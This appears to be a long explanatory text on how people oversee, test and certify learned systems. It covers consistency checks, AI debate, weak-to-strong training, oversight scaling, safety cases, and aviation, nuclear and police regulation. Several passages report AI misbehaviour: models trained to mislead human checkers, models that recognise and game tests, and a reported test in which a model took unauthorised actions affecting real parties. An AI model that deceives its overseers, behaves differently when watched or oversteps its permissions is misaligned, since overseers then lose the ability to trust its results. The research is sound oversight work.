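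An organisation can measure how well supervisors catch errors by seeding known errors into their work. Airport security staff regularly see fictional weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. This makes threats less rare, which helps staff notice them, and lets the airport measure how many each person misses. A police force could mix in candidate lists built from volunteers' photographs, with the right person left out. If an officer reviews 50 lists a day and one in 20 is a test, it takes about 40 days to collect 100 tests, enough to estimate a catch rate of 50 percent to within about 10 percentage points. The force would have to mark the tests afterwards so that nobody acts on them. The results are informative only if the seeded errors resemble the system's real errors.

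The arithmetic is also a reason to send people fewer cases. The supervisor in the first example lowers the error rate only for groups of cases in which the system errs more than about 4 percent of the time, so someone has to find those groups. A Swedish trial tested a version of this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. An AI system scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read each of the highest-risk scans and one read each of the others. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading Versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in about 80,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.1 without it, and their reading work was 44 percent lower with the system.

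The radiologists in the trial could also see the areas the system had marked as suspicious, so sorting the scans may account for only part of the gain. They also still read every scan at least once. An organisation that sends people only the doubtful cases will never see the errors the system made with high confidence, unless it also has people review a random sample of the other cases.

Doubtful cases may be hard for people as well. If the system errs on 10 percent of them, and the supervisor corrects a tenth of those errors but also overturns 2 percent of the correct answers, the error rate rises from 10 to 10.8 percent. Sending a case to a person helps only if that person has better information, such as an alibi or the suspect's height, or is better than the system at that kind of case.

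## Judging work that no supervisor can assess directly

Sometimes nobody is better at the task than the system or has better information. Suppose a learned system reads 40,000 documents from a fraud investigation and writes a 20-page summary. An investigator can compare every quotation with its source, but finding what the summary leaves out would require reading all the documents, which would take about two years at five minutes each. Or suppose a storm puts a power grid into a state that its simulator doesn't cover, and the system proposes a 30-step plan for restoring supply. No program can check either answer, and a reviewer who can't tell a good plan from a bad one adds little by reading it.

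A supervisor in this position can still look for signs of error that don't depend on knowing the right answer.

### Catching contradictions

If a system gives an event a 70 percent chance and its opposite a 50 percent chance, the two figures add up to 120 percent instead of 100, so at least one of them is too high by 10 points or more. A supervisor can work this out without knowing anything about the event.

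*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. A *consistency check* is a rule that if several inputs are related in a given way, their correct answers must also be related in a specified way. The tester looks for related inputs whose answers break the rule. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

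"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, because pawns are the only pieces that move in one direction, so its score should stay the same. On 200,000 random boards without pawns, the score changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 cases (0.09 percent). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, which fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

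Giving Leela enough computing power to search eight times as many positions reduced its failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved boards to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models to forecast events years ahead. The table gives the share of questions with a serious violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

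| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Linked probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last check compares two ways of calculating the chance that A and B both happen. One multiplies the chance of B by the chance of A given B, and the other swaps A and B. The results must be equal.

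Researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, then altered the records to see whether its bail decisions stayed consistent. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was made worse. They also tested a model that judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

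These models are far weaker than current ones. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that models now understand that probabilities add up to 100 percent but still sometimes misapply probability. The chess result is probably less dated, because Leela was already superhuman and still made errors that a beginner could recognise.

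An investigator could test the fraud summary similarly, by giving the system the documents in a different order and checking whether it names the same people. For the grid plan, the estimated time without power must not fall when a repair takes longer. The rules have to be true, though, and even one that seems obvious can be false. Adding a power line can harm a grid, because the new line changes how the current divides and can overload another line.

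### Why consistency does not show correctness

A useless system can pass the first two checks in the table perfectly by answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question. A system that writes summaries can also name the same wrong person every time. For years, the Dutch probation software consistently applied the formula for prisoners to people who weren't in prison.

Developers can remove the contradictions a check looks for without improving anything else. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, serious violations of the check that compares answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. A tester should therefore keep some checks secret from whoever trains the system, for the same reason that test images must stay out of the training data.

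### Setting two systems against each other

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide the points they disagree on.

Suppose one debater claims that about a million receipts add up to €50 million, and the other says the total is lower. The first must state a subtotal for each half of the receipts. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. The second debater picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the first must split it again. After 20 rounds only one receipt is left, so the judge can settle the dispute by checking 20 additions and reading that receipt.

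Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle a very large class of problems. In a small experiment, they showed a judge only six pixels of each handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment with language models. Models debated questions about stories before judges who could see verified quotations but not the full text. Human judges chose correctly between two answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. When weaker models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

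Those judges lacked information, but a judge can also lack ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate helped when only the debaters had read the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker reasoner, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. The fraud summary is like the first situation, since the investigator could understand any document a debater pointed to. The grid plan is more like the second, so debate is less promising there.

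Khan and colleagues found that, in their setting, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, contrary to the common worry that the better talker will win. This is presumably because true claims are easier to support with quotations. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) raises the harder problem that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

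Even when the debaters are real opponents, a dishonest one can present an argument of 1,000 steps with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is at fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes new rules to address this. One debater breaks the claim into steps, and the other only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. The first must then challenge a particular estimate. The paper's guarantee covers arguments whose conclusion stays the same under small changes in the estimates. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true is too sensitive to such changes. If each step independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being true, the whole chain has about a 90 percent chance, but at 99.9 percent per step, that falls to about 37 percent.

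### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the capable system to explain itself better. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a large model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

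Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions. When the researchers rewarded the large model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors checking them. Training for legibility, however, achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone.

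A system may learn to convince its checker instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary training on human approval had this effect. After a model was trained this way, people with a few minutes to check each answer were more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Kirchner and colleagues address this with the sneaky role, which shows the verifier many convincing mistakes during training. This is a good approach when the developer knows which solutions are wrong. Nobody knows that for a fraud summary or an unfamiliar grid emergency, so the method then depends on habits of clear writing carrying over from problems with known answers.

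### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may also have to train a system on tasks that they do badly themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could have done.

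Suppose a weak model scores 60 percent on a task, and a strong model scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 80 percent when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60 and 90. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap. Training on the weak model's labels without this reward recovered only about 10 percent of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

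A student can beat its teacher because it often already has the relevant ability, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, so the rule that fits the labels best is the right one. But if the teacher always marks long reports as good, "prefer long reports" fits the labels better than the truth does. Human mistakes are often systematic in this way. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human mistakes may be easier for future systems to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. They reply that researchers can study the problem now, on tasks where they can measure the result.

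More recently, researchers have tried to do without the teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that a model found consistent with one another, then trained the model on them. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. Because the method chooses labels for their consistency, it has the same weakness as consistency checks. The labels can fit together but answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

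### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails as the system gets more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get past another, and rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players also use. A supervisor with score *G* beats an opponent with score *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

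Equal players each win half the time, and a supervisor who is 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time. But those scores are for one game, and a more capable model isn't always much better at every game. So Engels and colleagues also measured how each role's score changed with the models' general ability, then estimated the supervisor's chances against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

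| Game | What the weaker side must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best of the four games, and better judges got better results while more capable debaters gained no advantage. But its 51.7 percent is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin between the two sides. The other three figures are also rough, because the models date from early 2025 or before, the games are much simpler than real work, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one.

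These estimates already allow for intermediate supervisors, where people trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step is easier than checking the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest model is 500 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability and 300 ahead in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. By Engels and colleagues' formula, checking the strongest model directly succeeds 15 percent of the time. One intermediate model raises this to 18 percent, and a second lowers it to 16 percent.

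No operator would accept a safety check that works 18 percent of the time. The estimates are a reason to keep the supervisor close in ability to the system it checks, for instance by choosing as supervisor the strongest system that people already have good grounds to trust.

### Judging a system by its track record

If nobody can judge a system's reasoning, people can still wait and check how often its predictions are right. But the share of correct predictions also depends on how hard the questions are. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect score is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters therefore have to be compared on the same questions.

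Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and AI systems in this way. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots, also scored as a team, by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

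On this scale, a lead of 20 points means roughly that when the bots gave the outcome a 50 percent chance, the professionals gave it 61 percent. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.1 percent. Professionals still took the top four individual places. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from another benchmark in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that forecasters receive the current market price on the benchmark's market questions. Of the entrants with enough results, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it, so a program that copied the price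 would have done very well. The objection applies to the superforecasters too, so it doesn't refute parity, but it does show that a good record on such questions is weak evidence of how well a forecaster does without a market to copy.

An even bigger problem is that track records build up on frequent events, while the worst failures are rare. Suppose one system estimates the chance of a national blackout at 1 percent a year and another estimates it at 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without a blackout is about 90 percent if the first system is right and 99 percent if the second is, so a decade without one barely helps show which is right. It would take about 330 years without a blackout for the record to favour the second system by 20 to 1.

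Testers can partly check forecasts of rare events by pooling different kinds of event. If a system gives 1,000 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each, about ten should happen, and a tester would soon notice if 50 did. But the system could be right about the group as a whole and badly wrong about blackouts. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis, but there is no historical rate for a kind of emergency that has never happened.

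### When a system can tell that it is being tested

For the fraud summary, a police force could measure how often the system is right on old cases in which the culprit is known. This assumes that the system treats an old case like a new one. A car's braking system can't distinguish a test track from a road, but a language model may detect a test because the case is too tidy or the people in it don't exist.

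Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those. A tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure would conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But only about 300 of those tests gave evidence about behaviour in real use, so the right limit is 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

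The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Either explanation would account for good behaviour during the test, but they differ in how the models would be expected to behave afterwards.

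A system may behave differently in tests than in use. Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual work, and operators can monitor the system in use. Monitoring won't avoid this problem if the system also behaves differently when it expects someone to be watching, and it detects harm only after the harm has begun.

### An argument that expires

If a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, people can rule out its causing one without knowing how it will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on this argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and it lists as a possible weakness that the models may be more aware of being evaluated than the company believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised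 its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is weaker evidence than an investigation with full access.

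An argument that relies on a model's limited capability stops holding once models improve enough. If a harmful task is eight times as long as the longest task models can complete, and the length they can complete doubles every four months, they will be able to complete the harmful task after a year. Evaluators also need to notice when models reach that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

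Once a model is capable enough, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards and on evidence about its behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can give reasons for disagreeing with their conclusions. This would let more people look for mistakes in the argument that a model is safe, though it would not make the model's work any easier to judge.

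## Approving the system, and approving it again after changes

One piece of evidence is rarely enough to decide whether to approve a learned system. The person deciding may have a test run only in daylight, a proof that assumes a working sensor, and a report on how often supervisors catch errors. Many industries require the developer to combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

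### A small safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The water tank with a learned controller is a small example. The main claim is that the level never exceeds 10 m. The argument is that a simple monitor starts closing the inlet valve when the sensor reads 7.3 m, early enough that the valve shuts before the water reaches 10 m even in the worst case. This argument depends on four smaller claims.

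| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reacts within a minute of a 7.3 m reading | Proof of the monitor's program | The proof assumes that the computer is running |
| The valve closes within 4 minutes | 3,000 timed closings without a failure | The tests used a new valve, and valves rust |
| The sensor reads at most 0.2 m too low | Comparison with a measuring rod at 20 levels | Nobody has tested the sensor in freezing weather |
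| The water rises at most 0.5 m a minute | The pump's rated output | Someone could fit a bigger pump |

The main claim is too strong because, by the rule of three, 3,000 closings without a failure show only that the valve fails less than about once in 1,000 times. The developer therefore has to replace "never" with a failure rate or add a second valve. An approver who worries about rust can also require the operator to time the valve every year.

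None of the four claims concerns the learned controller, because the monitor protects the tank whatever the controller does. An image-recognition system usually has no such protection, so its safety case has to cover its data and training.

### The York method

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using the example of a camera system that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

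Engineers first derive the detector's requirements from the hazards of the whole car. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These requirements make sense only when considered with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a detector could report a nonexistent sign every three seconds or so and still meet the second requirement, so the car must not brake in response to a single frame. The first requirement is also ambiguous, because a detector could meet it by missing one frame in twenty of every sign, which would hardly matter, or by missing every frame of one sign in twenty, which could kill someone. A better requirement would also limit how many signs the detector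 misses completely.

In the second stage, engineers turn the requirements into measurements they can make on a model. Paterson and colleagues use a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model has to score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Because a good result on one part of the score can hide a bad one on another, engineers also have to show that a model that reaches 0.90 meets all three original requirements.

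The third stage deals with data. The pictures in the example came from Germany and included signs that British roads don't have, so someone had to remove those signs. There were also too few pictures of heavy rain, so the engineers added artificial ones. They set some data aside for verification and managed it separately from the developers' data.

The developers then train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select one that balances misses against false detections. In the fifth stage, engineers verify that model on the separate data, which deliberately includes hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They can also add more and more artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, but they must then show that real fog on the car's routes is thinner than the fog that caused the drop.

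The last stage covers the finished car. Its computer may store the network's parameters less precisely than the developers' computers did, so engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use, and they repeat this stage for every update.

Using a system can reveal hazards missed in the first stage. When engineers applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found during deployment that the software could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they had to revise their list of hazards.

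Other teams have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, a wildfire alarm and an emergency brake. This is good evidence that engineers can use the method, but not that it makes systems safer, since nobody has compared these systems with similar ones built without it. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to choose precise safety measurements. They designed AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for large language models.

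### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Developers usually write safety cases to get approval, so they have an incentive to look for evidence in the system's favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases for this reason in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't, and that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe.

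The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service was safe anyway.

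One remedy is review by someone who loses nothing if the system fails. An independent firm advised on the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that the firm had not properly checked the work before supporting it. A reviewer therefore also needs the time, skill and access to repeat some of the tests.

Another remedy is to require explicit counter-arguments. For each claim, its writers and reviewers list ways it could be false and try to rule them out one at a time. The approver can then see which ones remain. In the tank example, "ice makes the sensor read 1 m too low" would remain until someone tested the sensor in winter. Such a list is more informative than a general statement of confidence, though it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought of.

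Some researchers also assign a confidence level to each claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes reopening a claim when confidence in it falls below a threshold, such as 95 percent. Such numbers need care, because if a case depends on four independent claims that each deserve 95 percent confidence, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent.

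### Aviation: small roles first

Aircraft makers can't put a safety-related system into service until an authority approves it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts learned systems into four levels by how they share work with people.

| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting old maintenance reports |
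| 1 | Helps a person to analyse or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Taxiing while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | A cargo drone that flies alone |

The developer also needs more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation engineers grade the potential harm from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at grades A or B, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The model must also have finished learning before it flies.

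EASA uses *learning assurance* in place of tracing requirements to code. The developer must show that they have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from the aircraft's requirements to the code going down the left side and tests of larger and larger parts going up the right. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. Engineers verify the trained model on their own computers, then again on the aircraft's hardware.

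EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general rules on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to build these rules into the regulations for each part of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September, EASA was still moving towards those more specific requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

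EASA's technical guidance has got further. In June 2026, it released a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a pilot school, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a more detailed standard. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only models that stop learning before use, and only grades C and below. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. They had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

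The American regulator, the FAA, has started from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is grade D and leaves the decision to the pilot. The company described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder. The project is a useful precedent for paperwork, but it provides little evidence about systems whose errors could cause a crash.

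The FAA also worries that the joint standard concentrates on how engineers develop a model rather than on the finished model. The agency wants figures for the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This seems right, because a careful process can still produce a bad model. But tests of the finished model can miss rare failures, so an approver also needs evidence about how it was developed.

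Design tools may face fewer requirements. EASA says that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer could then use an unapproved system to propose a bracket for an aircraft, as long as the usual strength calculations and tests would catch any bad design.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI. They offer advice on matters such as risk management and modular design, but don't create a separate approval route. In Britain, the company that runs a plant has to make the safety case, and any learned component has to fit into it. The company would find it very hard to claim a low failure rate for such a component, because the regulators have long been cautious even about conventional software.

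Applications are therefore easiest to accept when the functions that protect the plant do not depend on learning. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, has used generative AI to search its documents. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a more ambitious case, a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A simple, verified controller slows the robot at one radiation level, stops it at a higher one, and ignores commands that would override these limits. The robot is an illustrative example, not an approved system.

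Grid regulators mostly control results rather than software. European and North American operators must meet the single-outage rule, but no authority certifies programs that suggest switching actions the way EASA certifies aircraft equipment. An operator can therefore try a learned adviser without a long approval process, as long as people check its advice and remain responsible. But a regulator may learn about a bad system only after it has contributed to a blackout.

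### Policing: the buyer commissions the test

No outside body has to approve a face-recognition system before a British police force uses it. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced a new watchdog and said it would make clear that police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The watchdog will advise on standards, examine how police use the technology and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using a system.

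This improves on the present patchwork of rules, but it isn't approval in the aviation sense, because a force could apparently still start using a system before the watchdog examined it. The Home Office expects forces to start adopting the new search algorithm in 2027 but gave no date for the watchdog to begin work.

The Home Office also has several roles that are separate in aviation. It chose the new algorithm, commissioned its test, pays for live camera vans and will write the code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. It says it has "independently tested" the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory, which ran the test, is a separate organisation, although the government owns it. The laboratory reported unflattering results for the old algorithm, which is good evidence that it does not simply write what the Home Office wants.

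But a buyer can influence what the public learns even if the tester is honest. The Home Office had the first findings on the old algorithm for 21 months before the government published them. It now describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory's results support. It also cites a 10.5 percent fall in crime in Croydon during a trial of fixed cameras. That fall is measured against the same area a year earlier, so other changes could explain some or all of it.

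The watchdog would solve much of this problem if it commissioned the tests and published the results itself. Lee and colleagues propose a similar division of work, in which the developer builds the safety case, a government body or accredited third party checks it, and a registry keeps every version so that others can see what changed.

Separation can also fail in practice. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

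### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by use. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas:

- biometrics, including face recognition
- critical infrastructure, including electricity supply
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement, including some forecasts of reoffending
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

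A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. For aircraft, the Act leaves approval with the aviation authorities, which must build its requirements into their own rules. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is the first step.

For most uses on the high-risk list, including grid control, the maker assesses its own product, keeps technical records and declares that it complies. The rules are stricter for biometrics, where the maker can assess its own system only if it has followed recognised standards. Otherwise an outside body must assess it. For police systems, that body is a public authority that supervises the market.

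The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Watching the system in use

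Approval rests on evidence from the past, so the operator has to check that the system still performs as it did then. Suppose a police force expects 10 false alerts a week from its live cameras, based on its tests, the size of the crowd and the length of the watchlist. One week it gets 19. If false alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly *k* alerts in a week is

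10ᵏe⁻¹⁰ / *k*!.

Adding up the probabilities for 19 and above gives 0.7 percent. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the force should investigate.

The algorithm may still be fine. If the watchlist has doubled, the force should expect about 20 false alerts, so 19 is normal. Bigger crowds, a lower threshold or one lookalike who walks past every day could also explain the rise. A very low count deserves attention too. Two or fewer alerts would occur only 0.3 percent of the time, and might mean that a dirty camera is missing wanted people as well.

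With a limit of 19, a force that checks every week has a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if nothing changes. It can also easily miss a real problem. If the true average rises from 10 alerts a week to 15, a given week has only an 18 percent chance of reaching 19. Adding up four weeks works better, though the force has to wait a month for the result. It would expect 40 alerts if nothing had changed, and a limit of 57 would rarely cause a false alarm but would detect the same rise about two-thirds of the time.

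Counting alerts doesn't measure how many wanted people the system misses, so a force also needs tests with volunteers. Essex Police commissioned such a test of its live system, and researchers found that it recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than others. The force stopped using the system temporarily while it worked with the supplier on an update and sought another assessment. Monitoring should work this way, but here it depended on the force choosing to commission a test and act on the results.

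Audits, such as those by the Information Commissioner's Office in 2026, can establish whether a force has a named person responsible for the system, trains its users and follows its own rules. Passing or failing such an audit doesn't show whether the algorithm is accurate.

### What a change does to the evidence

A safety case makes it easier to see what a change affects. If the operator of the water tank fits a pump that raises the level by up to 0.6 m a minute, the claim about the pump is no longer true. If the fallback still took over at 7.3 m, the water could reach 10.5 m, so the fallback now has to take over at 6.8 m. The tests of the valve and the sensor are still valid.

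Engineers call this *impact analysis*. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose marking each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change, then renewing the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritised by cost and importance to safety. Software can repeat a proof automatically, but a person may have to review a field test. They cite research showing that this work is currently mostly manual, expensive and prone to error.

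Changing a single setting can undermine an approval. While testing the 737 MAX, Boeing let a flight-control program move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still used the lower figure. The program was conventional software, but a learned system's match threshold or watchlist limit could also end up different from the one in its safety case.

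Retraining affects far more of the evidence, because it can change every parameter in a network. Suppose an old version makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a new one makes 80. The new version is better on average, but 50 of its errors might be in cases that the old one got right. Supervisors who have learned where the old version fails would then look in the wrong places. An approver should therefore ask for a list of new errors as well as the average error rate.

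The operator may not know that the system has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models that another company runs and can update without notice. After an update, the operator's earlier test results apply to a model that is no longer in use. A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce changes. The operator can also run the same few hundred test cases every night. A sudden shift in the answers suggests an update, but this method detects only changes that affect those cases.

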